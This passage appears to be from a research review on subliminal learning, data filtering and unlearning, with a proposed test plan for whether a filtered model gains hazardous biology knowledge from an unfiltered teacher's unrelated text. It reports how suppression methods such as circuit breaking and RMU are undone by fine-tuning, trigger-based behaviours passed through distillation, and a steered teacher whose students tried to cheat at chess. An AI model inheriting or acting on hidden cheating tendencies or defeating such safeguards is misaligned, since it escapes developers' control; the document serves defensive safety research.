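Blank and colleagues also saw no effect with full fine-tuning when the teacher's preference came from an instruction. But when they steered the teacher instead, fully fine-tuned students acquired some of its traits, though less strongly.

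Later experiments suggest that the amount of data explains much of the disagreement. With 10,000 number lists, the preference transferred through low-rank adapters at a suitable learning rate, but no learning rate worked for rank 256 or full fine-tuning. With 250,000 lists, it transferred at every rank tested, and full fine-tuning approached the same level of transfer as the data grew to a million lists. Variety mattered more than repetition, since forty passes through the same 10,000 lists had less effect than two passes through 25,800 different ones. An adapter therefore seems to reduce the data needed to pass on a preference, but it isn't essential.

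It is less clear whether this holds for skills and rules. Every student in *Beyond Owls* used an adapter. The French rule transferred with rank-8 adapters on the attention layers, but when the adapters covered all layers, students never answered in French more than 1.0% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the rule transfers less strongly as the number of trainable weights grows. They did not test whether the larger adapters would succeed with more data, as they did for animal preferences.

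The groups also disagree about whether the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights, matters. Blank and colleagues found no subliminal learning with plain gradient descent, even when its training loss was similar to that of Adam, the usual choice. Nief and colleagues found similar effects with both optimisers.

### A function is not a body of facts

When the owl experiment appeared in 2025, a reader on an online forum suggested a harder test. A teacher model would learn to recite a made-up constant a couple of hundred digits long, and a student model would train on the teacher's unrelated outputs. The reader expected the student to fail, because those outputs should reveal only roughly how the teacher's weights had moved. The reader thought training on them might strengthen tendencies the student already had but wouldn't teach new ones. One of the researchers behind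 the owl experiment also doubted that a password of arbitrary length would transfer to the student.

The random-network result contradicts the prediction that only existing tendencies can pass from teacher to student. It is consistent with the student receiving only a rough copy of the teacher's skill, since even the best student's answers were off by 3.73 on average, compared with 1.05 for the teacher.

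A rough copy of a smooth function is useful because a nearly right answer still raises R², whereas a date has to be exact. The same 420 numbers also determine the function's answers to all 104 million inputs, so anything the student learns about them can improve many answers at once. To pass on a thousand unrelated facts, by contrast, the teacher's outputs would have to carry separate information about each, and the student would have to extract it precisely enough to answer correctly.

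Dubiński and colleagues did not test facts of this kind. Their students trained on sampled tokens alone improved at a skill they already had and learned to connect female names with French, but students learned the random function measurably only when they trained on soft labels.

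## Testing models trained on filtered data

Testing whether unrelated text can give a language model hazardous knowledge is easier if the model never had any. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models of the same design, some with documents on biology relevant to weapons and others with those documents filtered out. A filtered model can therefore serve as the reference that experiments on unlearned language models usually lack.

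### Training on Wikipedia after filtering and after suppression

Each model has 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a mix richer in scientific papers and instructions. The strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two of 6,178 listed terms, removing 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the later mix. The weak filter treated the web text the same way, but in the later mix it used a trained classifier to review the flagged documents and keep those that looked harmless, so it removed only 5.0% of that mix.

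For comparison, the researchers used circuit breaking to suppress the unfiltered model's knowledge. This method trains low-rank adapters so that activations on hazardous text point in a direction unrelated to the original ones, while activations on harmless text stay the same.

They measured hazardous knowledge with two stricter versions of WMDP-Bio. One has 868 multiple-choice questions that are harder to guess from the options. The other is a cloze test of 1,076 questions that never shows the model the options together. Random guessing scores 25% on both.

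| Model | Full WMDP-Bio | Stricter multiple choice | Cloze test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

Filtering had little effect on general knowledge. On MMLU, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the strongly filtered model 43.2%, and the weakly filtered model 44.8%. Models suppressed with circuit breaking scored slightly lower than filtered models on the multiple-choice questions and slightly higher on the cloze test, so the two approaches gave similar results at this point.

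The researchers then fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The suppression quickly stopped working, as happens with most unlearning methods, while the filtered models' scores did not change. If WikiText supplied the missing answers, the filtered models would have improved too, so the suppressed models must have kept the knowledge.

The filtered models' scores also show how much of the suppressed models' gain to count as recovery. A rise from 25% to 34% on the multiple-choice questions only brings a model level with one that never read the hazardous documents, so only the rise beyond 34% is evidence of recovered knowledge. On the cloze test, the filtered models score about 25%, so nearly the whole rise counts. The filtered models' unchanged scores don't rule out very small gains, because a model that acquired ten facts from WikiText would improve by less than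 one point on the cloze test.

Training on text that does contain the missing knowledge is a harder test. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is still not much training in absolute terms.

### What the test scores measure

Shortcuts can greatly affect scores on WMDP-Bio. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, which is higher than either filtered model scored on the full test. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three larger models the options without the questions, the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three chose the correct option for 405 of the 1,273 questions, so the researchers removed those questions to make the stricter multiple-choice test.

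On the 405 removed questions, the filtered models scored 49% and 57%, about twice what guessing would give. But these questions also measure some knowledge, since filtering lowered scores on them by 17–24 points, compared with about nine points on the questions that remained. A model that knows the biology may recognise a true statement among the options without the question. Removing these questions therefore probably discards some evidence of knowledge along with the shortcuts.

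The cloze test prevents the model from comparing options at all. It gives each possible answer a to question q a separate score,

score(a) = log p(a | q) / length of a,

and counts the highest-scoring answer as the model's choice. Dividing by length stops short answers from winning just because they contain fewer tokens. The researchers left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. The cloze test is also much harder. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.4% on the full WMDP-Bio but only 46.3% on the cloze test, so a score near 25% could hide some knowledge that an easier test would detect.

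Filtering might also have lowered scores by removing examples of multiple-choice questions from the training data. To check this, the researchers trained two models on about 99,000 such questions from other subjects. On the stricter multiple-choice test, the unfiltered model rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the weakly filtered model from 33.9% to 35.8%, so the gap between them barely changed.

The filtered models also did well on another set of biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They evidently lacked only the facts, not the ability to interpret the questions. Filtering therefore offers little protection against someone who can supply the relevant text.

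A gain can be hard to interpret, since even false documents often raised filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers in two ways, then mixed the results into the last stage of training. One version replaced technical names and numbers with plausible but wrong ones, and the other was full of misplaced high-school cell biology.

The researchers suspect test shortcuts, but another possible explanation is that some true content survived the rewriting. The instructions for the subtler version asked Claude to leave common knowledge unchanged, and the source papers were the kind the filter was meant to exclude. Testing the model only on facts that Claude had definitely altered would help separate these explanations.

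### What a filter misses

A filtered model is a good reference only if the filter worked. The keyword list caught about 98% of the hazardous documents in O'Brien and colleagues' test sets, although only 44% of the documents it flagged in the more varied set were hazardous. If a corpus contained a million hazardous documents, a filter that caught 98% of them would miss 20,000.

Harmless documents can also contain hazardous fragments. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a few words of it, and that the right prompt could draw this French out.

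Even a few errors can make data filtering much less effective. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. When the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish stories, the models became much better at predicting Spanish. Rathi and Radford found a similar pattern when they deliberately mislabelled some of their data. The first few errors weakened the filter a great deal, and further errors mattered less.

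These leaks matter because later training might recover what the model learned from them. A model may store a fact from a handful of documents but fail to recall it when asked, like many of the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested. A model trained on filtered data would fail questions about such facts, but training it on unrelated text might make some of them usable. In the secret-bit example, the 50% ceiling no longer applies once a few documents that reveal the bit get past the filter.

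O'Brien and colleagues' filters missed some documents, but training the filtered models on WikiText still had no visible effect. This suggests that the missed documents left little knowledge that ordinary training could recover. However, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, expect some recovery even from filtered models, given enough data or computing power aimed at the missing subject.

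It is unclear whether leaks become more serious as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better in larger models, up to 1.8 billion weights, and Roland and colleagues found the same up to five billion. But Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses. Shilov and colleagues point to research on data poisoning that found the number of documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of leaks, a developer training a larger model on more text would need a more accurate filter to get the same protection.

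### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford deal with hazardous fragments by filtering individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to preserve related biology. A small classifier decided whether each token was medical by reading the text on both sides of it, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. In one version, called loss masking, the model still reads medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. The other version replaces them with a blank marker.

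The researchers measured the effect as a slowdown,

slowdown = C / C₀(L),

where C is the computing power used to train the filtered model, L is its prediction error on medical text, and C₀(L) is the computing power an unfiltered model needs to reach the same error. For their largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with blanked-out tokens. In other words, an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model after less than one seven-thousandth of the training. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

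Token filtering also made medicine harder to relearn. To catch up with the unfiltered model, a document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much medical text as a model that had unlearned medicine with RMU. A model trained with loss masking needed three times as much, and one trained with tokens blanked out needed 13 times as much. Document filtering had only a small advantage over RMU, so some filtered models may not be far from their unfiltered versions.

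Rathi and Radford also trained simple classifiers on the models' activations. The classifiers distinguished medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one. But the filtered models were worse than the unfiltered model at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so they may only have been separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A model's ability to recognise a hazardous subject is therefore poor evidence that it knows anything about it.

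Token filtering still depends on recognising what to remove. The classifier detects medical content, but Rathi and Radford note that some influential tokens may not look medical. The outputs of an unfiltered teacher model could be an extreme case of this.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Instead of discarding hazardous documents, a developer can train on them and try to confine what the model learns to weights that are easy to delete. Shilov and colleagues reserve a small part of each layer for this purpose:

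1. Text labelled as hazardous updates only the reserved weights.
2. For text labelled as harmless, the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
3. Text without a clear label updates all the weights.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The main advantage is that this method tolerates missed documents. Once the reserved weights have started to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mainly updates them too. In one run of the bilingual experiment, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label. After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage was therefore

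965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%.

For data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every document that the filter misses.

Shilov and colleagues also used the method to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. They then retrained several models on biology and counted the steps each needed to match a model trained on everything.

| Method | Steps to relearn biology |
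|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 |
| Deleting reserved weights | 350 |

The extra filtering made only a small difference here. Models with their reserved weights deleted were just as resistant and kept more knowledge of the neighbouring sciences, but they needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same general performance. All the models were small, and the largest had 254 million weights.

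Roland and colleagues use a separate module for each subject, so that a developer can offer versions of one model with different knowledge. They tested this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Removing a module worked about as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and much better than filtering when only some documents had labels.

Neither method guarantees that the remaining weights are independent of the hazardous text. In Roland and colleagues' main experiment, documents on the restricted subjects also updated the shared weights half the time. Shilov and colleagues block such direct updates from labelled text, but unlabelled text still passes through the reserved weights, so what those weights have learned can affect how the others change. The measured leakage is small, but filtering gives a stronger guarantee, because a document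 left out of training cannot affect the model's weights.

A developer can also add removable weights to a finished model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) does this for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. Its method moves hazardous knowledge into new experts, deletes them, and then applies a light version of RMU to clean up any hazardous knowledge that remains. Because training on unrelated text easily reverses RMU, a model treated this way needs the same recovery tests as any other unlearned model.

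### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

If unlearning leaves knowledge in a model's weights, a developer can try copying only the model's behaviour into new weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, first tested whether the starting weights matter. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained two students to imitate the oracle's probabilities on text in both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

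Both students came to match the oracle almost perfectly. But when the researchers trained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual student learned it much faster than the oracle, while the fresh student learned at about the oracle's speed. A similar experiment with multiplication and division gave the same result. Since both students had imitated the same teacher on the same text, the difference must come from what the formerly bilingual student's weights already held. So even if a model's answers perfectly match those of a model that was never taught something, its weights may still hold that knowledge.

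In practice, a developer who wants to remove knowledge does not have an oracle to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore used unlearned models as teachers and fresh models as students. The students relearned the missing subject much more slowly than their teachers, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The teachers' weights still contained the knowledge, so their probabilities could have passed some of it to the students, but these results suggest that they passed on little.

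Training a fresh model is expensive, so the researchers also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned one:

θ(damaged) = (1 − α) · θ(unlearned) + α · β · N.

Here N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old weights to discard. A higher α made the model more resistant to relearning, but the model then took more training to repair. At its strongest setting, the method was as resistant as training on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% of the computing power, and it needed labels for 0.01% of the pretraining data.

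The test on WMDP was less convincing. Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B with α = 0.25 and no noise, which only multiplies every weight by 0.75. Dividing by 0.75 would restore the original weights, so this step destroys no information. Any removal had to happen in the distillation that followed, which used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. The model did become more resistant to relearning, but it scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, and other unlearning methods offered a similar trade-off.

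### Fast learning without stored knowledge

Most of these comparisons measure how quickly a model learns the missing subject. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can hold no information about the answers and still learn them very quickly.

Their simplest example has an input x that is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is x itself. The model's output is a · x, and its single weight a starts at zero. The output is therefore always zero and reveals nothing about the answer. With squared error, the loss is

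½ · (a − 1)²,

and its gradient at a = 0 is −1. One step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model then answers perfectly. It had no knowledge of the answer, but the input was already in a form that made the rule easy to learn.

The arrangement of the weights also affects whether the model can learn the rule. Suppose the output is a · b · x. With a = 0 and b = 1, the model again learns the rule in one step. With both weights at zero, it starts with the same output but never learns, because each weight's gradient is multiplied by the other weight. Removing the information can therefore leave a model that learns the rule quickly or one that never learns it.

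Rosati and colleagues then retested O'Brien and colleagues' models. They rewrote some of the weights in a form that left every answer unchanged, and trained the models briefly on questions from WMDP-Bio. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered, original form | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
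| Unfiltered, original form | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rewriting the filtered model closed the gap on the training questions, and rewriting the unfiltered model made it look more resistant than the filtered one. Since neither change affected what the models knew at the start, the speed of relearning is an unreliable measure of stored knowledge. On the other questions, the rewritten filtered model still scored six points below the original unfiltered one, but results varied too much between runs to draw a firm conclusion from that difference.

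Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may add little or no resistance once the form of the weights is taken into account. Their evidence covers only 293 updates, compared with 10,000 steps in the original experiment, and they limit their conclusion about these models to the runs they made. They also point out that filtering makes a model independent only of the documents that were filtered out. Harmless text may still teach much of what a hazardous task requires.

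Their argument concerns training that supplies the correct answers, so it does not undermine the WikiText result.

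## Judging transfer from an unfiltered teacher to a filtered student

WikiText did not help the filtered models answer hazardous questions, but text written by an unfiltered teacher might, because even a soup recipe written by the teacher can depend on its knowledge of pathogens. The 50% ceiling from the secret-bit example therefore doesn't apply, and a developer can't rule out transfer just because the text is about an unrelated topic.

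This case also differs from most experiments on subliminal learning, where the teacher is a copy of the student with an added instruction or a little extra training. Here, the unfiltered teacher acquired its hazardous knowledge in pretraining, and the filtered student was pretrained on different data. Even if both began with the same random weights, pretraining has since changed those weights a great deal. The theorem about models with a shared start covers only one small training step, so it does not guarantee transfer here.

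### Preferences passed between differently pretrained models

The best evidence on differently pretrained models comes from Tang and colleagues, who varied the starting weights, the order of the pretraining data, the corpus, the size of the model and its architecture. They trained teachers to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal. The teachers then wrote number lists, and each student trained on 10,000 of them. A control student trained with the same settings on lists from a model without the added preference. The gain was

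Δp = p(student of the biased teacher) − p(control student),

where p is the probability that the student's next word is the chosen animal, averaged over 50 test prompts.

The researchers repeated this with many training settings. They counted a run as an exceedance if the student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. To estimate how many exceedances chance would produce, they ran a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the results between the two groups.

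| Models | What differs between teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Nothing | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo | Corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo | Starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo | Corpus and starting weights | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia | Nothing | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia | Data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia | Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
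| Pythia | Data order and starting weights | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia | Size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | Architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row of the table shows more transfer than chance can explain. When only the corpus differed, for example, 785 OLMo runs beat every control, and chance would rarely produce more than 101. But the medians leave out the runs that failed to beat every control, so the typical gain across all runs was probably smaller than those medians.

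The second row is the closest match to a filtered student with an unfiltered teacher. It may understate the transfer, because O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed less than a tenth of the documents, so their filtered and unfiltered models shared most of their pretraining data. Giving the student different starting weights would not reliably prevent transfer. Doing so greatly reduced transfer in Pythia but made no clear difference in OLMo when the corpus also differed.

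Tang and colleagues found more consistent transfer with soft labels. The student continued passages of ordinary text, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next token. The preference passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, including pairs from the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. However, the probabilities themselves partly revealed the preference. In one test, a teacher that preferred bears ranked bear-related tokens among its ten most likely far more often than the original model did. When the researchers removed animal names from the labels, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one. An unfiltered teacher's soft labels could therefore contain hazardous terms that appear nowhere in the training text, and a developer who searches only the text would miss them.

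All of these experiments tested preferences, mostly for animals and a few for trees and colours, and none tested facts. The researchers also chose animals that the models already tended to name. The OLMo models gave their two animals a probability of about 2–4% before training, so the students only had to make an existing answer more likely, which counts as strengthening in the terms used here.

The signal can also be imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how training on a teacher's data changed the student's probability of naming each of 30 related answers. In 75.3% of 900 comparisons, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For instance, a teacher that liked emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". These teachers and students came from the same model, which is usually the easiest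 case for transfer. This imprecision matters more for facts than for preferences, because a preference is still recognisable from a similar colour, while a similar date is wrong.

### Number lists and ordinary text between model families

Several groups have tried to pass preferences between unrelated models using number lists, and most have found little or no effect. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for cats, dogs and tigers in both directions between OLMo and Qwen, and concluded that no transfer occurred. Qwen students of OLMo teachers named all three animals less often than the untrained Qwen model did. For example, tigers fell from 8.4% of answers to 2.6%. When Qwen taught OLMo, dogs rose slightly, from 11.9% to 13.2%.

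These comparisons used untrained models as the baseline, not students of a neutral teacher. Training on another model's number lists may itself make a student name tigers less often, which could hide a small positive effect. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found weak transfer through number lists between different base models. Together with the results for Pythia and OLMo, this suggests that the effect between families is small but not zero.

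Ordinary text passes preferences between model families much more easily. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, researchers asked Gemma 3 12B to answer open-ended questions with a hidden fondness for Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. They then removed anything that mentioned the subject, even indirectly. Models from the Qwen, OLMo and Gemma families all came to favour the subject after training on the remaining text. Sometimes the preference shifted to something related. For example, one model came to love Lenin after training on pro-Stalin data.

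This is probably because the filtered text still carried some meaning. Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, tested this on similar data. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted the embedding of an unbiased model's answer to the same prompt. They then averaged the differences over the whole dataset and searched a large vocabulary for the terms closest to that average. With an unbiased copy of the teacher for comparison, a term related to the hidden subject was among the 20 closest for 97% of datasets, with false alarms in 7% of cases. With other models, the figures were 57% and 11%. The closest words for one set of pro-Catholic answers included "compassion", "dignity" and "spirituality".

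A commenter on *Subliminal Learning Across Models* therefore preferred to call this "subtle generalization" and to keep "subliminal learning" for effects that do not pass between models. The distinction matters for hazardous knowledge because a careful search of a text could probably find information that a model of any family can learn from it, but a search for meaning may find nothing if only a closely related model can learn the information.

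A faint religious tone can run through thousands of answers, each pushing the student in the same direction, but it is hard to see how tone could convey which of four enzymes is the right one. With ordinary text, the greater risk may be that an unfiltered teacher mentions a relevant fact while answering a question about something else.

### The closest tests of factual knowledge

No published experiment appears to have trained a filtered student on an unfiltered teacher's unrelated outputs and then tested it on the missing facts. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues came closest in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026). They trained teachers on GPQA (very difficult science questions) or ARC-Challenge (school science questions). They then trained students on 3,000 of the teacher's number lists or 3,000 of its answers to general questions.

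For the smallest student, Qwen3-0.6B, the researchers also used a clean teacher that had not trained on the test. The table shows the students' scores after training on sampled tokens.

| Test | Training data | Before training | After a clean teacher | After a benchmark-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Number lists | 26.3% | 28.3% | 29.8% |
| GPQA | General answers | 26.3% | 26.3% | 31.3% |
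| ARC | Number lists | 50.0% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| ARC | General answers | 50.0% | 49.2% | 57.3% |

The GPQA experiment comes closer to testing memorised facts, because its teacher trained on questions used in the test. But the test has 198 questions, so the 1.5-point advantage from number lists amounts to only three questions. Even the 5.1-point advantage from general answers is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 4.5 points.

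The 8.9-point advantage from number lists on ARC, which has 1,172 test questions, is more than four times its standard error. But this teacher trained on a separate set of questions, so it may have passed on a better way of answering school science questions, or multiple-choice questions in general, instead of particular facts. Most of the results also come from a single training run each. ARC scores hardly changed for the Gemma students trained on number lists, but training on ARC had not improved their teacher either, so this is only weak evidence against transfer. None of the students was pretrained on filtered data.

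Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers to refuse a request if it contained a trigger. Students trained on sampled outputs refused triggered requests 1.7% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% for the untrained models. Students trained on soft labels refused 20.5% of the time. Like this rule, a fact affects a model's answers mainly when the relevant question comes up. If facts transfer the same way, soft labels are more likely than sampled text to pass them on.

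An informal experiment described online tested the transfer of arbitrary information more directly. A researcher gave a Qwen model eight long random passwords in its instructions, then trained a copy without those instructions to match its probabilities on ordinary prompts and responses. The copy became no more likely to produce the passwords. In a follow-up, information presented as something the model liked transferred much better than information presented as a password. The information was in the teacher's instructions, not its weights, so this is only indirect evidence about knowledge from pretraining. Still, the passwords did not transfer even though the conditions were otherwise favourable, with identical models and soft labels.

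### An invented case

Suppose a filtered model scores 26% on 868 four-choice questions about hazardous biology. A company trains it on an unfiltered teacher's answers to cooking and travel questions, and its score rises to 34%. The company wants to know whether the teacher has passed on hazardous knowledge.

The gain should first be large enough to rule out luck. If the two scores came from independent samples of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

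√[(0.26 · 0.74 + 0.34 · 0.66) / 868] ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 points. The eight-point gain is about 3.7 times as large, so luck in the choice of questions is an unlikely explanation.

But the model answered the same questions both times, so a paired test is better. Let b be the number of questions that went from wrong to right and c the number that went from right to wrong. The standard error is then

√[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n,

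where n is the number of questions. The model went from about 226 correct answers to about 295, so b − c = 69. Unrelated sets of answers would give about b = 218 and c = 149, and the formula would again give 2.2 points. A model usually keeps many of its answers after fine-tuning, however. With b = 119 and c = 50, the standard error falls to 1.5 points. The paired test also picks out the questions that changed, which the company can check for shared shortcuts or for facts that appear in the training text.

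Neither calculation covers differences between training runs, which can be large. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether students answered in French after a female name, and three students trained in the same way did so on 15.0% to 38.8% of the relevant prompts. The company should therefore repeat the training with several random seeds and report the average.

Even a reliable gain to 34% would not show that the model had learned anything hazardous. Without an unfiltered teacher, the filtered models trained by O'Brien and colleagues scored about 34–35% on a test of 868 questions chosen to be harder to guess.

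### Train another student on a filtered teacher's text

The most informative first control is a second student, trained with the same settings on a filtered teacher's answers to the same prompts. If it also reaches 34%, the unfiltered teacher's hazardous knowledge is not needed to explain the gain. If it stays at 26%, some difference between the teachers matters. If it reaches 32%, the remaining two-point gap is smaller than the standard error of the difference between the two students, calculated by treating their scores as independent.

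The filtered teacher should be a separate model that differs from the student about as much as the unfiltered teacher does and writes as well as the unfiltered teacher. Using a copy of the student could make the comparison unfair, because models usually learn more from their own copies than from differently pretrained models.

Dubiński and colleagues used a similar control to test whether a tendency to cheat could pass through number lists. They added a steering vector to a teacher to make it cheat at a computer chess game, and its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games. Students of teachers with random steering vectors of the same strength, or with no vector, tried to cheat in at most 7.3%. This shows that training on the outputs of a teacher altered at random is not enough to cause this much cheating.

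A filtered teacher is a less exact control because filters also remove harmless documents. If the unfiltered teacher knows more ordinary microbiology, its student may gain from that. The company could reduce this problem by training the filtered teacher on the harmless documents its filter removed by mistake.

### Check the answer format, then remove the options

Training on a teacher's answers often makes a model follow instructions more reliably. Suppose the scoring program could read only 76% of the filtered model's answers before training, and all of them afterwards. The original score of 26% would then mean that 34% of the readable answers were correct (26 / 76), so better formatting alone could explain the whole gain. The company can avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the four options, as Łucki and colleagues did.

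That still leaves shortcuts in the options, so the next step is a cloze test, which never shows the options together. The filtered models trained by O'Brien and colleagues scored at about chance on a cloze test. Prompts designed to draw out the missing knowledge also had little effect, especially on the cloze version.

The company can estimate how much the cloze score should rise if the model has gained new facts. Each newly learned fact raises the chance of a correct answer from 26% to near certainty, so 69 more correct answers would require 69 / 0.74 ≈ 93 facts, or 11% of the questions. Learning the same share of facts on a 1,076-question cloze test would raise the score from 25% to about 33%, a rise of roughly four standard errors, which the test should detect. The real increase might be smaller, because cloze questions are harder and a model can recognise an answer that it couldn't produce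 unaided. But if the score stays at 25%, the model has probably not learned 93 usable facts.

### Let a coin decide which facts are true

A rise on the cloze test would point to knowledge, but that knowledge could be recovered from hazardous documents that slipped past the filter. It could also come from reasoning with general biology. Facts that nobody could have known or inferred remove both possibilities. The secret-bit example suggests how to build such a test:

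1. Invent 1,000 facts, each with two equally plausible versions. A fictional scientist might be born in 1948 or 1949.
2. For each fact, toss a coin to decide which version to teach to the first teacher. Teach the other version to the second teacher.
3. Have both teachers answer the same unrelated prompts, and delete anything that refers to the invented facts.
4. Train one filtered student on each teacher's answers.
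5. For each fact, check whether a student gives a higher probability to its own teacher's version.

Without transfer, each student should agree with its teacher on about 50% of the facts, with a standard error of 1.6 points. A general preference for later dates would raise agreement on some facts and lower it on others, and better formatting would make no difference. If students repeatedly agreed with their teachers on 55%, the extra agreement would have to come from the training data. This would prove that transfer had occurred, but that much transfer would not make a model useful for anything that needs exact answers.

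If the students stayed at 50%, the result would apply most directly to facts taught by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found signs that models store such facts differently from those they learn in pretraining. A more realistic version would put the coin-toss facts in the teachers' pretraining data, but pretraining the teachers is affordable only if they are small.

### Try a student from another base model

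The last control is to train a student from a different model family on the same text. If that student also improves, and the earlier controls have ruled out a test artefact, the text probably states or hints at some of the facts. The company should then search the text for material related to the questions the student newly answers. If only the original student improves, the signal may depend on similarities between its weights and the teacher's.

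The second student must also lack the knowledge, or it may recover what it already knows instead of learning from the teacher. That rules out most ordinary models. The student must be able to learn the material, which the company can check by training a copy of it directly on the facts, as Dubiński and colleagues did with letter counting.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for the invented case.

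| Explanation | Filtered teacher's text | Format corrected | No options shown | Coin-toss facts | Student from another base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer format | Similar gain | Gain disappears | Little or no gain | No gain | Often gains |
| Multiple-choice shortcuts | Similar gain | Gain remains | Little or no gain | No gain | Often gains |
| Recovery of facts that slipped past the filter | Similar gain | Gain remains | Gain remains | No gain | Gains only if it has latent knowledge too |
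| Strengthening of weak knowledge | Smaller gain | Gain remains | Gain remains | No gain | Probably little gain |
| Transfer through facts stated or hinted at in the text | Little or no gain | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain if traces survive the deletions | Gains |
| Transfer through a hidden signal | Little or no gain | Gain remains | Gain remains | Gain | Probably little or no gain |

Real results may combine several rows. For example, the filtered teacher's student might reach 30%, with half of the original gain coming from better formatting and the rest from facts in the text. Strengthening and hidden transfer are especially hard to tell apart without the coin-toss test, because both depend on the teacher and may not appear in a student from another model family.

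A negative result in any column is weaker evidence than a positive one, because transfer depends so much on the models and training settings. Tang and colleagues found that their smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion weights, but acquired little from any of them. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that had a preference for cats. A fully fine-tuned student named cats in 3% of answers, while a student with a rank-1 adapter did so in 87%. Penalising large changes to an adapter's weights also strengthened the effect. The company should therefore test the settings it plans to use as well as some that favour transfer, and repeat the test if it changes the teacher or the training method.
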